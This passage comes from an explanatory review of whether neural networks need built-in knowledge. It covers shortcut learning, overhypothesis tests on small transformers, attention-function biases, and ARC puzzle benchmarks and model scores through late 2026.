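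In some of the training sets, every word always had the same role. If animals were always A and objects always B, a network could learn that an animal in third place means "repeat the fourth word" and an object there means "repeat the fifth", without comparing any words. The test reversed the roles. After "pen cat pen cup dog", the rule gives "cup", but a network using the shortcut would answer "dog".

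Networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 words failed this test when every word had a fixed role in training, but those with a much larger vocabulary passed. The shortcut requires the network to store one fact per word, so it takes 100 facts for 100 words and 10,000 facts for 10,000 words. Checking whether two words match takes the same computation in both cases. This would explain why networks with a larger vocabulary were more likely to learn the matching rule, even though both solutions fitted the training data equally well.

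Li and Webb also changed the networks' internal activity at the third word from its average for one rule to its average for the other, and counted how often the answer changed to match. It did so in none of the cases with 50 words, 5% with 100 and nearly all with 500 or more. With 100 words, training on ten rules instead of two raised the figure to 95%. The networks had evidently learned to represent the rule separately from the words.

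Multilayer perceptrons developed the same behaviour, but they took about 40,000 training steps to reach their best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformers. So the transformer's design made learning faster but was not necessary. This result is more persuasive because Webb had earlier argued for building in a relational bottleneck to help networks learn such rules. But it covers a narrow ability, since the test words had all appeared in training and only their roles were new. The networks also developed only one of the three mechanisms that researchers have found for this kind of task in large language models.

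### Do language models form overhypotheses?

Kemp's marble model explains how experience could teach children the overhypothesis that things with the same name share a shape, but it has a separate layer for learning about categories in general. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether small transformers learn this overhypothesis just by predicting the next word.

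The training text described 32 categories in sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Each category had a fixed shape word, while the colour and texture words varied, so every blicket was "mundi". A version of Kemp's model applied to the same data gave strong support to the rule that each category has one shape, so the regularity could be learned from the data. The transformers always picked the correct shape for familiar nouns, but did so only 50–52% of the time for new nouns, where guessing gives 50%.

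That result is weak evidence about overhypotheses, because the transformers had no way of knowing the new category's shape. Someone who believes that every bag holds marbles of one colour still can't name the colour in an unopened bag. In a fairer follow-up, the transformers first read one sentence about a new noun, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", and then had to predict a zull's shape. The correct word's average rank improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The transformers had apparently become more likely to repeat a recent word, without learning anything about zulls.

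Another possible explanation is that the transformers couldn't tell the new nouns apart. Training had never adjusted their vectors for these nouns, and Cacioli found that the nouns produced almost identical activity inside the network. A transformer with this problem can't apply what it has read about zulls to zulls alone, even if it has the right overhypothesis. The text was also highly repetitive, with only about 350 different words, and this kind of training led Li and Webb's networks to take a shortcut. Cacioli's experiment shows that a regularity in the data is not always enough, but it doesn't rule out learning an overhypothesis through ordinary training. Lake and Baroni's network, trained on thousands of episodes in which word meanings changed, did learn to use new meanings from a few examples.

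### The same training data, different behaviour elsewhere

Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, found that two designs trained on the same text and equally good at predicting it behaved differently on other text, so data doesn't determine everything. A transformer's attention has several parts called heads, which normally all use the softmax, so a word gains weight only if others lose it. Kang's team replaced the softmax in some heads with a sigmoid, which sets each word's weight independently.

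They trained a 124-million-parameter language model on general web text, using five mixtures of heads and repeating each five times. They then measured perplexity, where lower is better, on 15 other kinds of text without further training. The table shows three of the mixtures and some of the texts.

| Text | All softmax | Half and half | All sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text like that in training | 21.26 | 21.37 | 21.79 |
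| Tweets | 133.65 | 140.10 | 152.92 |
| Film reviews | 82.82 | 83.72 | 88.93 |
| News | 24.47 | 24.75 | 24.81 |
| Computer code | 14.40 | 13.77 | 11.67 |
| Biomedical papers | 64.29 | 60.51 | 47.24 |
| Other scientific papers | 104.98 | 99.50 | 76.86 |

Using only sigmoids raised perplexity by 2.5% on familiar text and by 14% on tweets, but lowered it by 27% on the scientific papers in the last row. Sigmoids alone did best on 8 of the 15 kinds of text and worst on 6. Kang and colleagues suggest that the softmax suits short, informal text, where a few words carry most of the meaning, and that the sigmoid suits long, technical text, where relevant information is spread out. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and two of the 15 kinds of text don't fit it well.

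The paper compares the choice of function to core knowledge in infants, but people are not known to make the assumptions built into either function. The experiment is more useful for showing that training performance can hide a design's biases. The softmax did slightly better on familiar text, so a developer who tested only on that text would have had no warning of how much worse it would do on scientific papers. The results come from one small model size, so the gap may be smaller in larger models trained on more varied text.

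Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* that the best design also depends on the training text. They trained more than 6,000 small language models on seven datasets of English, code and mathematics questions, using functions tuned to each dataset. Tuning helped on all seven. Functions tuned to English also worked well on code, but functions tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard ones on English. The benefit was larger for models that specialised in one type of mathematics question (3.5 to 7.5 percentage points) than for a model that answered all types (1.3 points).

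The tuned functions contained only 128 numbers, so they could not have stored many answers. Functions tuned on text with the words scrambled worked very badly, which suggests that the original ones had captured something about the structure of the text. In another test, the researchers left most of a network at its random starting values and trained only the parts that represent words. Accuracy on a set of mathematics questions was 22.3% with standard functions and 39.5% with tuned ones, so the tuned network was evidently closer to a solution before training.

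These tests mostly used new examples from the training distribution, so they show that a better bias can make learning more efficient, but not that it helps a model generalise outside that distribution. The models had at most 120 million parameters, and the advantage might disappear at the scale of today's leading systems, though Teney's team found that it persisted with somewhat deeper models and more data. They accept that many abilities improve reliably with scale, but argue that language models without outside tools still struggle with new combinations and longer inputs, and that scaling is an expensive way to address this.

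### Built in or learned?

Teney's functions don't clearly belong to either side of this debate, because the researchers learned them from data and then froze them as part of the next network's design. Evolution may have given animals their wiring rules in much the same way. This is also compatible with Sutton's position, since he objects to people building in their own discoveries, not to a machine keeping the results of earlier learning.

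Ebtekar and colleagues treat both kinds of knowledge together. Their measure of simplicity is still the length of the shortest program, but the program can draw on all the information the learner already has. A computer without a copy of *Hamlet* needs the whole text, or at best a compressed version, to specify the play, while a reader who knows where to find it needs only the words "Text of *Hamlet*". A network already trained on a large collection of text or pictures therefore has a different simplicity bias from a new one, because many patterns have become easy for it to describe. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that an ideal learner of this kind can do much worse than another method only if that method already contains information about the data that the learner lacks. This result holds whether the information came from a designer, evolution or earlier training, although no real computer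 can carry out the ideal procedure.

A designer who builds in an assumption has to know that it is true, whereas one who relies on data has to find examples on which a shortcut fails or uses more of the network's resources than the rule, and enough combinations to cover the possibilities. Redhardt and colleagues could do this because they had written the process that generated their tasks. They point out that for real data this process is mostly unknown, so nobody can yet say which training set would be varied enough.

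## What do puzzles designed to be new show about built-in knowledge?

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a large model's training data contained something like a test question. François Chollet tried to avoid this problem by designing puzzles that each have their own rule and that people can solve with assumptions they have had since infancy. If machines could solve the puzzles only when someone had programmed in the same assumptions, that would be strong evidence for Goyal and Bengio's hypothesis.

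### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers who know the task in advance can "buy" as much skill as they want with hand-written knowledge or training data. Chollet's definition of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring new skills, takes both into account. In simplified form, each task contributes

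$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

to a learner's score. "Priors" here means everything the learner already knows or assumes about the task, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what its examples show. If two programs with the same priors become equally good at a puzzle, one after three examples and the other after 3,000, the first is more intelligent.

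Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet tried to hold some of them constant. His puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), give every solver the same few examples and assume a short, published list of priors. The list comes from research on core knowledge in infants and covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet excluded words, arrows and pictures of cats because people have to learn what those mean.

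Chollet does not think these priors suit every problem. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. The puzzles therefore measure a human kind of intelligence. Chollet also argues that general AI systems should have core knowledge hard-coded, a prediction that later results can test.

### One grey square in each row

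*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes an ARC puzzle on a 3 × 3 grid. Each input row has one grey square, and each output row is a single colour. Here is a version with two examples.

| | Input 1 | Output 1 | Input 2 | Output 2 | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | □ □ ■ | green | ■ □ □ | red | □ □ ■ |
| Middle row | □ ■ □ | yellow | □ ■ □ | yellow | ■ □ □ |
| Bottom row | ■ □ □ | red | ■ □ □ | red | □ ■ □ |

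Most people would answer green, red, yellow, because a grey square on the left means red, one in the middle means yellow and one on the right means green. But the examples also fit another rule, in which the middle row is always yellow and the other rows are red if the grey square is on the left and green otherwise. That rule gives green, yellow, green.

There are 27 possible inputs and 27 possible outputs, since each of the three rows can take any of three colours. The two examples give the outputs for two of the inputs, so $27^{25}$ functions, or about $6 \times 10^{35}$, still fit. A person reaches one answer by assuming that the grey square is an object on a background, that its position matters, that each row depends only on its own square and that every row follows the same rule. Only 27 functions meet all these conditions, and only one of them fits both examples.

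The first two assumptions are core knowledge about objects and geometry. The others are closer to a general preference for simple, reusable rules. An ARC solver needs both kinds, but that preference is not on Chollet's list of four.

### The scores since 2024

AI programs did poorly on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, for about five years. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best program in a 2024 contest solved about 54% of a hidden set. An early version of OpenAI's o3 then solved 76% of a different hidden set, or 88% when it could reason for longer. Puzzles in the newer ARC-AGI-2 set usually combine two or more rules. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored only 3% on this set.

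ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, much like the disguised video game that Dubey's team gave to people. The player has to discover both the goal and the rules. According to *Schema* (2026), an agent's score on a game depends on which levels it completes and how many actions it takes. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent completes it in $a$ actions, it earns $(h/a)^2$ of the credit when $a$ is larger than $h$. An agent that completes every level but takes ten times as many actions as the baseline on each therefore scores 1%, so an agent with a score near zero may still have completed many levels.

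The table uses scores from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. It adds later scores reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) and a launch score from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | — | — |
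| Best model at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | — | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The same two changes tripled GPT-5.6's score in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Zeng's team had the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%, although the team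 reran low-scoring games and kept the better result.

These changes improved the models' memory and working methods but added no knowledge of objects or space. The low scores of early 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the models lacked core knowledge. Newer models also account for much of the progress, since the best score in the standard setup rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September.

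About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and people could solve every one. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who got stuck. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in the adapted setup, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

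Astra took notes on objects, their positions and the rules that governed them, in a shorthand it made up for each game. Goyal and Bengio wanted networks to represent the world in roughly this way, and Astra did so without anyone designing a slot or a module for each object.

### Large models, tiny networks and a program search

Large general models have the highest scores, which is evidence against Chollet's view that AI needs hard-coded core knowledge, at least for solving these puzzles. The scores are a poor measure of efficiency in Chollet's sense, because his formula counts all of a learner's experience and these models have trained on a vast amount of data. The number of actions in a game measures only the last small part of that experience. High scores are also expensive. Astra's 99.9% cost about $19,000 for a set of 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about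 $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they completed it.

Much smaller networks can also learn to solve some of the puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's tiny recursive model, which won the foundation's top paper prize in 2025, has only 7 million parameters. It applies the same network repeatedly, revising a draft answer each time. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that the model scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half and got almost the same results.

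Neither network had seen any text or photographs, so a learner can pick up a fair amount of what ARC-AGI-1 requires from about a thousand puzzles. But the designers still supplied some assumptions. Vakde's network encodes each square's position in its grid, which builds in some geometry. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained on copies of the puzzles with the colours swapped or the grids rotated, which teaches the network that these changes don't affect the rule.

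The small networks seem to learn a narrower skill than large models. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". A tiny recursive model trained on puzzles from the same generator got 7.4% of the test grids right, while Qwen3.5-27B, a general model with 27 billion parameters, got 63.5%. Larger networks trained from scratch may do better, since Faisal reports one with 76 million parameters that scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest.

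AlexNot, which Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), searches for a short program that turns each example input into its output. It uses no neural network. Instead, it starts with some candidate programs, alters them and keeps those that best combine accuracy with brevity. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide which changes it tries. In the grey square puzzle, for example, detecting that every output row has a single colour would let the search skip programs that colour each square separately.

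AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. The winner of the 2025 contest, a neural system called NVARC, scored 24% on hidden puzzles at $0.20 each, more than 5,000 times the cost. Combined, the two systems scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. AlexNot's programs evidently solve some puzzles that NVARC can't, but the 24% and 31.53% may come from different sets of hidden puzzles, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of AlexNot's contribution.

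AlexNot is good evidence that built-in core knowledge can replace a lot of data and computation. It doesn't show that such knowledge leads to the highest accuracy, and on that point the results so far agree with Sutton's bitter lesson. Its efficiency also needs qualifying, because the formula counts priors as well as experience, and AlexNot's designers wrote its priors knowing what ARC puzzles look like.

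### Which rule did the model find?

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model found the intended rule. In a 2025 study, Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler test items, and to state their rules. With the grids written as numbers, o3 got up to 77% right, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often and choose the one with the second-lowest number. Both rules fit the examples, and Claude's even gave the right answer, but they depend on the numbers used to represent colours, which have no meaning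 in the puzzles.

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because the researchers could not classify the rule for about 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, though that is unlikely. People also never saw the numbers that encoded the colours, so they could not have used them as a shortcut. People mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' output referred more to cells, rows and values.

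The models did far worse with pictures. Even with programming tools, o3 produced the right grid in only 29% of cases, but it stated the intended rule in 40%. So accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the right rule, because the model may fail to apply it. These models date from 2025, and current models may not state the same kinds of rule.

Mondorf's team examined the internal representations of newer models instead of asking the models to state rules. Puzzles had similar representations if they involved the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when their rules were otherwise quite different. These groupings did not match the human concepts that the puzzles were meant to test, such as "inside and outside". The models had formed real abstractions, but these only partly matched those the designers intended.

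### Using the same rule again

Someone who understands the grey square rule can colour a new grid, and can also work backwards from the output green, red, yellow to grey squares at the right, left and middle. *PotARCin* tests this kind of flexibility. For each puzzle, a model has to write a program for the rule, judge five examples, invent a new example, repair a spoiled one and work backwards from an output.

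Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested five models from early 2026 on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The three proprietary models solved 84–89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but the five models passed all five tests on only 21–58% of them. Some of this drop comes from requiring a pass on every test, because a model that passes each test 90% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 59% of the time. The models' results also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

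On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests in only 1–8% of cases. The new puzzles were probably harder than the old ones, and the team had checked only that at least one colleague could solve each in the ordinary way. Without human scores on all five tests, it is hard to say how much worse the models did than people would.

Mondorf's team used a simpler check, giving models ten test grids for each puzzle. The best model got all ten right for fewer than 24% of puzzles, which the team interprets as inconsistency. But if the 63.5% of grids that Qwen3.5-27B got right had been spread randomly across puzzles, it would have gotten all ten right for only about 1% of them. Its correct answers were concentrated in certain puzzles, as expected if it found the rule in some and missed it in others.

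Beger and colleagues had found a similar inconsistency in their 2025 study, when they ran each model three times on the same 48 ConceptARC items. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but a model's stated rule stayed in the same class (intended, unintended or incorrect) across all three runs for only 54–56% of the items they could compare. A rule stated in one run is therefore a weak guide to how a model will solve the same puzzle next time.

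Newer models still struggle with pictures. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, 53% of failures were perceptual and only 5% came from abstract reasoning. The perceptual failures included mistakes about size, direction and alignment, so one weak point may be basic geometry in real images. Basic geometry is on Chollet's list, but the test doesn't show whether building in knowledge of geometry would help more than better visual training.

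### How long does a puzzle stay new?

ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles secret, so each rule is new, though the kind of puzzle isn't. Vakde says that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. *PotARCin* cites reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, concluded that models at the time were still limited by what their knowledge covered. Practice can make a very large difference, as it did for one model in Compositional-ARC.

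A change of format is a better test of novelty. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that gap came from the test setup, as Zeng's results show, but some newer models have a similar gap. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Both tests rely on the same core knowledge, so skill at one kind of puzzle doesn't automatically carry over to another, even when they share that knowledge.

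In a March interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), Mitchell doubted that language models yet had the kind of world model people use to deal with novelty. By September, Astra was working out the rules of hidden games and using them to plan, which is hard to explain unless it has some such model. ARC Prize considers this real progress in generalisation but notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

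Developers had about five months between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's result, and they don't publish enough about their training data to show how much practice on similar games contributed. The first scores on a new format are the least affected by such practice. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI systems can both apply known ideas and come up with new ones.
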